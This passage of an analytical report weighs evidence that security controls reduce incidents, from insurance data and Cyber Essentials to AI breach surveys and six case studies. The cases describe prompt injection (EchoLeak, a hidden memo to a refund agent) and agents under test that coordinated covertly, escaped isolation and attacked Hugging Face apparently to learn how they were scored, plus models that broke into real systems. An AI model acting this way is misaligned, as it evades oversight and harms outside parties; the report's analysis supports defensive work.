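The hardening score of 5.58 depends on what happened to the 4% of companies without the control, though Woods and Seymour write that the size of the result "should not be understated". In a sample of 1,000 companies where 2% of the hardened ones had made a claim, four claims among the 40 without hardening would give a score of 5, and two would give 2.5. Those 40 companies would also be unusual, because a company that hasn't done something nearly everyone else does has probably neglected other things as well.

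In the two patching rows, a fast target for high-severity vulnerabilities scores higher than one for critical vulnerabilities, even though critical ones are more dangerous. Only a quarter of companies try to patch high-severity vulnerabilities within a week. Those companies are probably more careful in general, and the target's score reflects that too. Marsh also asked about each company's target rather than its actual patching times, so a company that set a target of seven days but usually took thirty could honestly answer yes.

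Marsh warns that the scores can't be multiplied, because it considered each control separately and companies tend to adopt controls together. Multiplying the scores for hardening and privileged access management, for example, would imply that the two together make a company about sixteen times safer.

### Why a 99% control can look weak

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) has the most puzzling results, because it looks much more effective for individual accounts than for whole companies. In a Microsoft study of individual accounts, MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. Google found that a prompt on the user's own device stopped 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. Marsh's score for MFA in whole companies was only 1.44, which corresponds to about 31% fewer claims. This was the lowest score of the eleven controls that Woods and Seymour compared from the report.

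Part of the difference probably comes from incomplete coverage. If a company has 200 accounts, each with a 0.5% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that an attacker gets into at least one is 63%. If MFA cuts the risk to each account by 99%, the company's risk falls to 1%. If the company leaves 20 accounts without MFA, the risk is 10%, even if attackers don't seek out those 20.

Marsh's own figures partly fit this. The 1.44 is for companies that required MFA in all three situations the questionnaire covered: remote logins, administrator accounts and access to the most sensitive data. None of the three scored above 1.25 on its own.

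Attackers also have ways in other than stolen logins. If stolen logins caused a third of all claims, even perfect MFA could prevent only that third, which would give a score of 1.5. The Microsoft and Marsh results could then both be right, because Microsoft measured how well MFA protects accounts and Marsh measured how often organizations are breached by any route.

But two of Marsh's three MFA questions scored below 1, at 0.85 and 0.84. Taken literally, the administrator score means that companies requiring MFA for administrators were more likely to file a claim than companies that didn't. Marsh reads that score as showing no discernible effect. It seems much more likely that the companies requiring MFA were larger or more attractive to attackers than that MFA increased their risk.

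Woods and Seymour give another example of the same problem. Among ransomware victims, 69% of organisations with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% without it. MFA does not restore locked files, so the organisations that had it were probably better prepared in other ways, such as having a practised recovery plan.

### Marsh's 2025 update

Marsh repeated the analysis two years later, and hardening ranked first again. According to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), it was followed by software that checks computers for suspicious behaviour, logging and monitoring, staff training, and, in fifth place, incident planning. The subtitle of Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) wrongly ranks incident planning first.

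By 2025 most companies had most of the controls. Risk & Insurance reports that the share of companies with a target for patching critical vulnerabilities rose from 53% to 89% in two years, and that multi-factor authentication was nearly universal. Marsh therefore looked at how thoroughly companies used each control.

- Each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with the monitoring software went with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Going from a quarter of the machines to all of them would mean about 27% fewer breaches, if the steps compound.
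- Companies whose MFA could resist phishing had a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than companies with weaker MFA.
- Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious cyber event.

Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that the quality of training seemed to matter more than the number of sessions, and that companies with a monitoring centre did better if they kept adjusting its alerts. These findings agree with Woods and Seymour but aren't independent confirmation, because Woods and Seymour's sources included Marsh's 2023 report.

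The effects are also modest. A 13% reduction corresponds to a signal strength of about 1.15, far below 5.58. Rehearsals mostly prepare people for what happens after a break-in, so it is surprising that they would prevent one. Marsh suggests that rehearsals lead companies to improve their other controls. This is plausible, since a team that rehearses losing access to its servers will probably notice that nobody has tested the backups. But it is just as plausible that companies with the time and money for rehearsals were safer to begin with, and Marsh's comparison can't separate the two explanations.

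The rapid rise in patching targets also calls for some caution. Marsh's 2023 report describes the controls on its list as minimum requirements for getting insurance, so a company had a strong reason to write down a target, and doing so takes only a few minutes.

### Cyber Essentials on paper

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is the closest thing to a test of a whole checklist. The government launched it in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks from the internet. It covers firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection, and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus has the same requirements but adds independent testing. Suppliers need a certificate for some government contracts.

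*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) tested the five controls on paper. The researchers drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 recorded in a public database over two years. They studied the networks of four small and medium-sized businesses, including a hotel and a web developer, to work out which of the vulnerabilities would affect each business. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would have helped.

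Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 affected at least one of the businesses. The controls fully mitigated 95 of those 137 (69.3%), partly mitigated 40 (29.2%) and did not mitigate the other two. The often-quoted 98.5% combines full and partial mitigation.

Such and colleagues reviewed settings and interviewed staff instead of attacking the systems, because an attack might have disrupted businesses that had no spare systems. They also assumed that each business would follow the rules almost perfectly and install every patch on time. For 38 of the 40 partly mitigated vulnerabilities, the business had to wait for a supplier to release a patch.

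Woods and Seymour add that real attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random. They use the few that give them the most for the least effort, so protecting against 98.5% of a random sample of vulnerabilities could mean stopping a much smaller share of attacks. Such and colleagues say clearly that their study left out phishing, dishonest employees and attackers with a particular target in mind. Woods and Seymour also call the study's four businesses hypothetical, but they were real.

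Some of these limits were left out when other people repeated the results. The government's evaluation of the scheme cites an earlier, 2015 version of the study as showing that the controls mitigated 99% of internet vulnerabilities. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) describes the same 2015 study as finding that they mitigated 131 out of 200, or about 66%, so the 99% presumably includes vulnerabilities that were only partly mitigated. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page goes further and tells businesses that the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats".

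### The government's evaluation

For its *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired a consultancy that surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one.

The evaluation relies mostly on opinions. For instance, 82% of the certified organisations were confident that the controls had improved their protection. The consultants did not try to measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer successful attacks. Attacks may be rare at any one organisation, and victims often don't want to talk about them.

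The consultants also asked organisations to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they would have adopted each control without the scheme. The average answers ranged from 8.4 for secure configuration, user access and updates to 9.2 for firewalls. If those answers are accurate, the scheme changed very little, because most of its users would have done nearly as much without it. DSIT points out that people may overestimate how careful they would have been.

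Some of the interviews support DSIT on this. A large company said that Cyber Essentials had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 machines near the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. Somebody had to count the old machines to fill in the form, which shows how a checklist could prevent an incident, though we can't tell from one story how common this is.

The most common main reason for first getting a certificate was that government contracts required it (35%). An organisation that wants the contract more than the security might do only the minimum. But the requirement can also bring in careless organisations, which have the most to gain and would never have volunteered.

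### From 60% to 92% fewer claims

The strongest claim for Cyber Essentials is that organisations with its controls make 92% fewer insurance claims than others. The figure comes from the *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) by IASME, the company that runs the scheme. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), IASME's government partner, used it in its *Annual Review 2024* (2024). In a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, the UK government said that it had always believed in the scheme and "can now prove" that it works.

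The figure has changed quickly. In the NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022), certified small and medium-sized businesses were 60% less likely to claim. The 2023 review put the reduction at 80%. Over two years, certified organisations went from claiming at 40% of the others' rate to claiming at 8% of it. The scheme covered the same five areas throughout, so it probably didn't become five times better. The kinds of organisation in each group may have changed, or there may be so few claims that a few more or fewer make a large difference.

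According to DSIT, the 80% figure comes from comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. Using the same policy is sensible because "claim" then has the same meaning in both groups, but the groups could still differ in size, industry or attitude to security.

### How a useless certificate could look effective

This is confounding, a misleading association that arises because the companies that adopt something already differ from those that don't. Suppose every company is either careful, with a 0.5% chance of making a claim each year, or careless, with a 3% chance. A certificate doesn't change either rate, but careful companies are much more likely to get one, so 95% of certified companies are careful, compared with only 20% of uncertified ones. The table covers one year for 4,000 certified and 4,000 uncertified companies.

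| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies | 3,800 | 800 |
| Their claims, at 0.5% | 19 | 4 |
| Careless companies | 200 | 3,200 |
| Their claims, at 3% | 6 | 96 |
| Total claims | 25 | 100 |
| Claims rate | 0.625% | 2.5% |

The certified companies make 75% fewer claims, even though the certificate did nothing to reduce claims. An insurer could discover this by comparing certified and uncertified companies that are equally careful. The claim rate is 0.5% for careful companies and 3% for careless ones, with or without a certificate. But the insurer would first need to know which companies are careful, and the certificate may be the best evidence it has.

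With the claim rates in this example, differences between companies could explain a gap of at most 83%, not the full 92%, and only if every certified company were careful and every other company careless. To widen the gap from the 75% in the table to 92%, certification would have to cut each certified company's claims by about 68%. So the scheme could be quite effective and the official figure could still exaggerate its effect. If careless companies had more than six times the claim rate of careful ones, certification could have a smaller effect, and might have none, and the gap could still be 92%.

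A certified company is a better risk for an insurer whether certification made it careful or only identified it as careful, so the distinction matters little for setting prices. A company deciding whether to get certified, or a government deciding whether to require certification, needs to know whether certification itself makes companies more careful.

Surveys of incidents can mislead in the opposite direction. DSIT cites research in which half of Cyber Essentials users said attackers had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never had a certificate. Attackers may prefer certified organisations because they tend to be larger, or certified organisations may notice more attacks because someone is looking for them. The survey therefore doesn't establish that certification doubles the danger, just as the insurance data doesn't establish that it removes nearly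 all of it.

A requirement that applies to everyone avoids part of the problem, because careless companies can't opt out. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms. IASME quotes the company as reporting around 80% fewer security incidents and attributing the reduction to the scheme. This is better evidence than a comparison with unrelated firms, but the network may have bought new software or trained its staff in the same period. A fairer test would introduce the requirement for a randomly chosen half of the firms a year before the rest and compare the two groups' losses. None of the studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed was a randomised trial.

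### Compliance without security

Even a company that meets every requirement can be insecure if the requirements have gaps. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens and colleagues audited three American standards, for federal tax information, card payments and the electricity grid. They found 148 security problems that could remain in an organisation that followed a standard exactly and did no more. Experts who worked with the standards examined 49 of these, confirmed 36 in their own organisations, and thought another ten could plausibly occur elsewhere.

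Stevens and colleagues found gaps in documents, not incidents, as did Madhavan and colleagues in their later audit of NIST's AI RMF. But Stevens and colleagues had people check the gaps against real workplaces, so their results are harder to dismiss as pedantry. The logging rule in EN 304 223 has a gap of this kind.

Other companies meet a requirement in form but not in practice. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst et al., 2017) examines this in American hospitals. It distinguishes substantive adoption, in which a hospital makes a security practice part of its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which a hospital adopts the practice mainly to look respectable to outsiders. The study combines records on more than 5,000 hospitals with data on 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013.

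Angst and colleagues found that having more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches in hospitals. It helped in hospitals they classed as substantive adopters, though the benefit took time to appear. In symbolic adopters, the technology was less effective and breaches were more likely.

However, Angst and colleagues used a statistical model, not direct observation, to sort the hospitals into two groups based on their breach histories and characteristics such as size, age and ownership. Smaller and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be placed in the symbolic group. Some of them may have cared a great deal about security but lacked the money for enough staff to do it well, which would make "symbolic" an unfair label.

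In DSIT's survey, 42% of the 53 organisations that were certified to ISO/IEC 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic sets of controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that an organisation can have a well-audited system for managing security and still lack some basic protections, such as firewalls or up-to-date software.

The retailer could truthfully tick every box on its checklist even if the refund agent's controls were only symbolic. For example, the employee who approves refunds above $50 might click "approve" without opening the customer's email, and the person assigned to read the log each morning might only check that it exists.

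### Acting on a correlation

Woods and Seymour think it would be a mistake to ignore all of these studies, even though confounding could explain so much. They argue that a correlation can still guide action if people also understand technically how the control works. Even without the insurance data, there is reason to expect patching to help, because an attacker can't use a flaw that a patch has removed. The data show that slow patchers do suffer more losses, which is consistent with that mechanism.

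The same reasoning applies to the other findings. Closing an unused port removes a way in, so the result for attack surface is believable even if the figure of 5.58 is not. MFA has an obvious mechanism for blocking the use of stolen passwords but none for preventing ransom payments. Rehearsals can directly limit the damage from a break-in but only indirectly help prevent one. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance-industry body, reports that many incidents still come from phishing, weak passwords, unpatched software and misconfigured systems, so these controls address flaws that attackers use.

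A company that knows how a control works can predict the direction of its effect but not its size. The size hardly matters for closing a port, which takes a few minutes, but it matters when the control is expensive. DSIT estimates that Cyber Essentials costs a business with fewer than ten employees £1,894 on average, including the work of meeting the requirements. Suppose such a business has a 2.5% chance of a serious incident each year. If certification really prevented 92% of incidents, it would pay for itself within a year as long as an incident cost more than about £82,000. If it prevented only 25%, an incident would have to cost more than about £303,000. A very small business could reasonably buy certification in the first case but not in the second, unless it needed the certificate to win contracts.

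For the retailer, this is a good reason to do routine security work such as patching first. The refund tool runs on a server, and an attacker who gets in through an unpatched flaw could delete the $1,000 limit. The MFA results also show why coverage matters. A refund limit that doesn't apply to discount codes leaves a gap, just as a second login step does if it doesn't cover twenty accounts.

Patching won't stop the injected email. Woods and Seymour similarly note that none of the controls in their review would prevent fake videos of company executives, because the faker never has to break into the company's network. The sender of an injected email doesn't have to break in either, because the retailer has published an address for people to write to. There is no insurance data on the daily limit on refunds, but how it works is as clear as how a patch works.

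## What is known about incidents in deployed AI systems

Nobody seems to have published a study that compares security incidents at organisations that adopted an AI security framework, such as SAIF, OWASP's lists or the AI RMF, with incidents at organisations that didn't. Compliance is much easier to measure than incidents, but *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) points to a lack of figures on whether companies that monitor their AI systems comply better with the rules.

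The claim that organisations with structured AI oversight report 45% fewer AI-related security incidents is best ignored. Shadow AI Watch (2026), which makes the claim, takes the figure from a compilation of statistics by the firm Practical DevSecOps and doesn't name any study that measured it.

A proper study would also have to decide what counts as adopting a framework. The AAA-ICDR Institute's *The AI Governance Gap* reports, from a survey of 500 senior leaders at large organisations, that nearly nine in ten had a formal framework for governing AI but only about one in five said it worked. IBM's 2026 breach study found that only 32% of organisations had a finished AI governance policy. A researcher who only asked companies whether they had adopted a framework would count most of them as adopters, including many that had produced a document but changed nothing else.

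### IBM's 97%

The best-known evidence comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these organisations, 13% reported a breach that involved their own AI models or applications, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI.

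Because it has no comparison group, this figure is weak evidence that access controls prevent AI breaches, though people often read it as showing that they do. If nearly every company lacks the controls, nearly every company with a breach will lack them too, even if the controls do nothing. The number of breached organisations is also small. It is 13% of 600, or 78, of which about 76 lacked the controls and two had them.

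The usual measure for data of this kind is the odds ratio. The odds that a company with an AI breach lacked the controls are 97 to 3, or about 32. The odds ratio is this number divided by the same odds for companies without an AI breach. A ratio of 1 means the two groups don't differ. If 90% of the other companies lack the controls, their odds are 90 to 10, or 9, and the ratio is about 3.6.

| Share of companies without an AI breach that lack the controls | Odds ratio |
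|---|---|
| 80% | 8.1 |
| 90% | 3.6 |
| 97% | 1.0 |
| 99% | 0.3 |

The same 97% could therefore occur whether the controls help a lot, do nothing, or are associated with more breaches. The small counts add to the uncertainty. If exactly 76 of the 78 companies lacked the controls, and 90% of other companies also lacked them, the ratio is 4.2. If two more of the 78 had the controls, it would be 2.1.

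Official statistics give only a rough idea of how common such controls are. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 24% of British businesses that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it had security practices to manage its risks. If the other 76% all lacked access controls, the odds ratio would be about 10. But the question covered any security practice, and some of those businesses had no AI to protect yet, so the survey is a poor substitute for the missing comparison group.

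IBM's governance figures are also inconsistent. Its 2025 report gives the share of organisations without policies to manage AI as 63% in one place, and the share without "policies or processes to mitigate AI risk" as 87% in another. Perhaps respondents understood the two questions differently.

IBM also found that 39% of organisations with an AI governance policy used an AI governance framework. All of these organisations had suffered a breach, so the figure doesn't show whether frameworks prevent breaches. The report links governance policies to breaches that cost about $147,000 less, or roughly 3% of the average cost. That difference is small, and companies with policies probably differ in other ways as well.

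The retailer's two main worries, a false refund and a leaked address, would not show up in this data. IBM defines a breach as an event that puts confidential records at risk, and a false refund exposes none. A leaked address would be too small to appear, because it exposes one record and each breach IBM studied involved at least 2,960.

### A closer comparison in the 2026 edition

IBM's next study covered 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five had an AI-related breach, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. This time IBM also reported on the whole sample, of which 40% used access controls on their AI models and data.

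Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the study, gives a more exact figure of 21% for AI breaches. This figure can be used to reconstruct a comparison, but the counts are approximate.

| | AI breach | No AI breach reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lacked AI access controls | 116 | 245 |
| Had AI access controls | 10 | 231 |

On these counts, 32% of the organisations without controls had an AI breach, compared with 4% of those with controls, an odds ratio of about 11. This is much better evidence than the 97% figure, and it is consistent with the technical case for limiting who and what can access a model.

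The odds ratio still depends on the two questions measuring the same thing, and they may not. Emerging Europe notes that "proper" controls include role-based access and multi-factor authentication, but the 40% may include companies with weaker controls. Suppose 30 of the companies with an AI breach had some access controls but only ten had proper ones. Counting all 30 as having controls would reduce the odds ratio to about 2.5.

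Hindsight could also inflate the difference. A company that has just had a break-in usually investigates and finds a missing control, while a company whose AI nobody has attacked may assume its controls are fine. The comparison also includes only organisations that had a breach of some kind.

IBM warned in 2025 that its sample isn't scientific, that margins of error don't apply, and that the sample probably leans towards organisations with more mature security. IBM also draws a new sample each year. *Governing at Machine Speed*, a 2026 paper on enforcing AI policy, interprets the fall in strict approval processes for AI from 45% to 38% as a sign that controls are regressing. But the two percentages come from different samples, so the fall may only reflect a different mix of companies.

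### Two surveys with a gap between careful and careless companies

Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access tools, surveyed 205 security and infrastructure leaders. Organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed reported a 76% incident rate, compared with 17% for those that limited AI to the access its task required. For the retailer, excess access would mean an agent that can see every order instead of only the signed-in customer's.

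Overall, 59% of the 205 organisations had an incident or strongly suspected one. If every organisation either limited its AI's access or gave it too much, only about 60 limited it, and about ten of those had an incident. The order of events is also unclear, because an organisation may discover that a system has too much access only after an incident.

Kroll, a risk consultancy, commissioned a larger survey of 1,000 security decision-makers in late 2025. Among organisations with very low cyber maturity, 89% had an AI-related incident within two years, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity. Maturity here means the general quality of a company's security, so it would include patching and staff training as well as AI-specific measures. Mature companies probably notice more of their incidents, so the true gap could be wider.

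Both firms sell help with the problem they measured, but their results point in the same direction as IBM's and the insurance data on ordinary controls. A retailer with no other information has reason to lean towards believing that limited access reduces incidents, but not to believe the multiple of 4.5 that Teleport advertises.

### What the surveys call an incident

Survey estimates of how common AI incidents are vary widely, largely because the surveys count different things. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* describes a survey by the security company Check Point, and eWeek's *AI Governance Gap Widens as Enterprises Report Security Incidents* describes one by DigiCert, which sells digital certificates.

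| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 | A breach through the organisation's own AI, among organisations with a data breach | 13% |
| IBM, 2026 | The same | 21% |
| Check Point | An AI-related event, including unapproved use by staff and attacks that used AI-generated content | 54% |
| Teleport | An AI-related incident, experienced or strongly suspected | 59% |
| Kroll | An incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years | 76% |
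| DigiCert | An AI-related incident or a vulnerability | 78% |

Check Point's survey could count an employee pasting a customer's complaint into a chatbot without permission. It could also count a phishing email that a criminal wrote with AI, even if the company that received it had no AI of its own. DigiCert's figure includes companies that may have prevented an incident by finding and fixing a weakness before anyone exploited it.

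For comparison, DSIT and the Home Office found that 43% of British businesses, and 69% of large ones, reported a cyber breach or attack of any kind in a year. Most of those involved phishing. The median cost of the most disruptive breach was £0, while IBM's average in 2026 was $4.99 million. IBM studies serious breaches at organisations that agreed to long interviews, whereas the British survey includes any phishing email that somebody noticed.

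IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that the most common causes of breaches targeting AI were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. Attackers therefore got in most often through the software and cloud services around the model, which ordinary security teams already know how to check. Prompt injection accounted for 17% of AI incidents in 2025, or about 13 organisations. In 2026 it was one of the two most expensive types, at an average of $5.89 million, though that average probably also comes from a small number of organisations.

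### Six cases set against the frameworks

Individual incidents can show which control failed, but surveys usually can't. In some of the six incidents below, an outsider attacked a system, while in others an agent did something nobody wanted without an attacker's help. Some happened in products that customers were using and others during a developer's tests, though people often don't make either distinction.

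| Case | Cause | Setting | Control that failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers' test attack | Flaw in a product in use | Filters on input and output |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Outside attack | Customer deployments | Protection and limits for access tokens |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Outside attack | Customer deployments | Checks on software updates |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents' own actions | Developer's test | Isolation of the agents |
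| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Agents' own actions | Developer's tests | Network restrictions |
| Binance, October 2026 | Outside attack | Company's internal tool | Not public, probably limits on the tool's authority |

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let one crafted email send private data to an outsider. Researchers at Aim Security found it, and Microsoft fixed it before anyone was known to have used it, so it was a vulnerability rather than an incident. Google and OWASP had both already listed prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive data as risks. Copilot had a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on what its answers could link to, but the researchers got past both. An auditor checking Copilot against SAIF's input and output validation would have found both controls in place. Limiting what Copilot could do would have helped more, because an assistant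 that can send data out shouldn't handle a stranger's email and confidential files together.

**Salesloft Drift** is an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer databases. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens, which let one program log in to another, to copy data from the databases of hundreds of companies without tricking a model. SP 800-53 has long covered protecting and replacing such credentials, and its control AC-6 covers limiting what they give access to. The AI frameworks match the incident less closely. SAIF's "insecure integrated component" is about flaws in software connected to a model, which only loosely describes a supplier losing its customers' tokens. CoSAI published its guidance on agent identity eight months after the attack.

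A company that used Drift couldn't have prevented the theft from Salesloft, but it could have restricted each token to the data a chat assistant needs and to connections from expected places, and watched for unusually large downloads.

**LiteLLM** is an open-source program that passes requests between applications and AI models. According to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), attackers put malicious code into two versions of it in March 2026, when it was present in about 36% of cloud environments, and collected credentials from thousands of organisations. The paper attributes the incident to trust in a verified publisher. OWASP's agentic list already had an entry for supply-chain vulnerabilities, and Google's definition of model source tampering includes the software a model depends on, so the paper overstates the gap when it calls this a blind spot that "no current policy document addresses".

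Google's list would still have misled some of the victims, because it assigns source tampering to model creators alone. The retailer struck that risk off its worksheet for this reason, but its developers would have been exposed to it if they had put LiteLLM between the refund agent and the vendor's model. The practical control is to install only versions that someone has checked, and to keep credentials where a compromised helper program can't read them all.

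**The break-in at Hugging Face**, a platform for sharing AI models, began in July 2026 with agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. The "rogue actions" risk in Google's SAIF broadly covers this, but nothing in the framework would have led a reader to expect hundreds of agents to organise themselves. Specific advice to restrict agents' network access and communication with one another appeared three months later, in the joint federal practices.

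Hugging Face wasn't running these agents and had no say in how OpenAI contained them, so it couldn't use any framework's agent controls. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an AI system as the source of a control incident and the target as the victim of a cybersecurity incident. This event was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

**Anthropic's test incidents** look similar but had a more ordinary cause, a configuration mistake. Between July and September 2026 the company disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but the mistake had connected them to the internet. Network restriction was a standard control long before language models, but the tests lacked a check that the restriction worked. Instructions about the limits of a test are a poor substitute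 for a closed connection, particularly when the instructions are wrong. Anthropic also judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Anthropic has since set out further controls, including checks on every route to the internet before a test starts and live review of network logs. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) calls these sensible but notes that Anthropic didn't measure how much each one helps.

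**The Binance theft** in late October 2026 was by far the most expensive case. Hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange. According to Futurism, the company's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in *The Jerusalem Post* that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI. The public accounts don't establish which control failed. If the tool had access that the attackers lacked, this was a confused deputy attack, and the relevant defences were the frameworks' limits on permissions and independent approval of large payments. Staff training and identity checks are the defences against sham interviews, and AI frameworks would add little to them.

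### Naming a risk is easy

At least one published framework had already covered nearly all of these risks, at least loosely. This is easy to do with broad categories, which fit almost anything. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) tested its own categories on 133 incidents from a public database and placed every one. The largest category was misuse, with 81 cases, and a category of that size can't have been much help to anyone deciding what to build.

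A better test is whether a careful reader would have changed the design in time. For EchoLeak, a reader of Google's 2025 paper on agents might have limited what the assistant could send out, but the paper came out only shortly before the flaw became public. For Drift, the older government catalogue was the better guide. The Hugging Face case fails the test because the warning was too general to act on.

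These six cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Companies don't announce the attacks that a control such as a refund limit stopped, so cases like these can't show how often controls work. The Drift and LiteLLM attacks do match IBM's breakdown in one respect, since the criminals targeted credentials and connected software and did not need to manipulate a model.

### Why the records can't settle it

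The public record of AI incidents is large but was not built for measuring security. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, which held 1,365 records. The paper keeps the 1,123 records from 2020 to 2026 that concerned governance after deployment, and describes them as a sample of publicly visible failures. Because the database leaves out companies that had no failures, it can't be used to compare companies that adopted a security framework or risk standard with those that didn't.

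*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. That share has probably changed since, but a count of "AI incidents" will still include biased decisions and invented facts as well as break-ins.

There is no common definition of an incident either. Suppose a hidden memo makes the refund agent pay out $200. IBM wouldn't count it, because no records were at risk. It isn't a control incident under the October practices, because an adversary gave the instruction. It would probably meet the broader federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which includes violations of law or security policy. The AI Incident Database might include it if a newspaper wrote about it. The OECD's incident monitor is looser still. Its software labelled *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026),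 an entry about an opinion poll, as an incident or hazard.

*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that the main incident databases are voluntary and use different definitions. NIST published slides for a May 2026 workshop in which a presenter counted about 23 organisations working on incident reporting, seven on AI or algorithmic incidents, six on breach tracking, and 19 industry groups that share information about threats.

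Even perfect incident reports would leave out how many systems are in use. Thirty refund agents paying false claims would be a 10% failure rate if shops ran 300 such agents, but only 0.01% if they ran 300,000, and nobody knows the real number. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), from the same workshop, proposes a database that would list AI systems before anything goes wrong. It would be tedious to maintain, but without something like it, a rise in incidents may only mean that more companies use AI.

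Companies also choose what to disclose. Among British businesses that identified a breach or attack, 40% reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the company. Companies also can't report incidents they don't detect, and 24% of respondents to Check Point's survey could not confirm whether they had had an AI-related incident. Anthropic published its four cases after looking for them, and a developer that didn't look would have fewer incidents to disclose. Ranking companies by disclosed incidents would therefore penalize those that search most thoroughly.

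### Attempts to improve reporting

NIST covered much of this in IR 8621, its November 2026 report on the workshop, whose scope is broad enough to include all six cases. The report's areas for future work include monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing incident information and developing resources to help model developers prepare. A usable record needs these basics, so as of late 2026 the federal government was still working out what to collect. In July, *AI Security Priorities* had similarly called for a taxonomy of AI security incidents, curated data sets and ways to share details without exposing a company's secrets.

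Other industries have solved parts of this problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It considers when reporting should be mandatory, how voluntary channels can work alongside mandatory ones, and whether to collect reports of near misses. Near misses seem especially valuable for AI agents because they include cases where a control worked, such as a blocked refund, which a database of failures omits.

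The main choice is between compulsory and voluntary reporting. Compulsory reporting includes companies that would rather keep quiet, though they may report as little as the rule allows. Voluntary, anonymous reporting tends to produce franker accounts from fewer people. The Carnegie Mellon slides suggest having both, with a compulsory federal repository whose reports officials can investigate and a separate channel that removes names. The compulsory repository matters more for measuring whether frameworks work, because an incident rate can't be calculated from the accounts of an unknown fraction of companies, however frank they are.

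Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a campaign by the Future Society, a non-profit, for a national database of AI incidents, like those for aviation accidents and faulty medical devices. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. To compare incidents across companies with different controls, researchers would need both a database and a record, made before each incident, of which controls each company had.

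### How large a study would have to be

Suppose 2% of companies with AI agents have a serious incident each year, and a framework halves that to 1%. The number of companies needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly rates. The 1.96 comes from a significance level of 5%, meaning that a framework with no effect would produce an apparent difference only one time in twenty. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning that the study would detect the real difference four times in five. With 2% and 1%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 companies in each group. Researchers would expect about 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other.

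| Rate without the framework | Rate with it | Companies in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | About 200 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | About 10,800 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | About 23,500 |

The survey rates include suspicions, vulnerabilities and unapproved chatbots, so one of the lower rows is more likely for events that cause substantial financial losses. If incidents were as common as the surveys suggest, the study would need only a few hundred companies, and somebody could run it next year.

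The third row also applies if a framework halves the risk but only half of its adopters carry it out. Their average rate is then 1.5%, and the study needs nearly five times as many companies as it would if all of them carried it out. Checking whether the controls work at each company would be expensive, but probably cheaper than recruiting another 17,000 companies.

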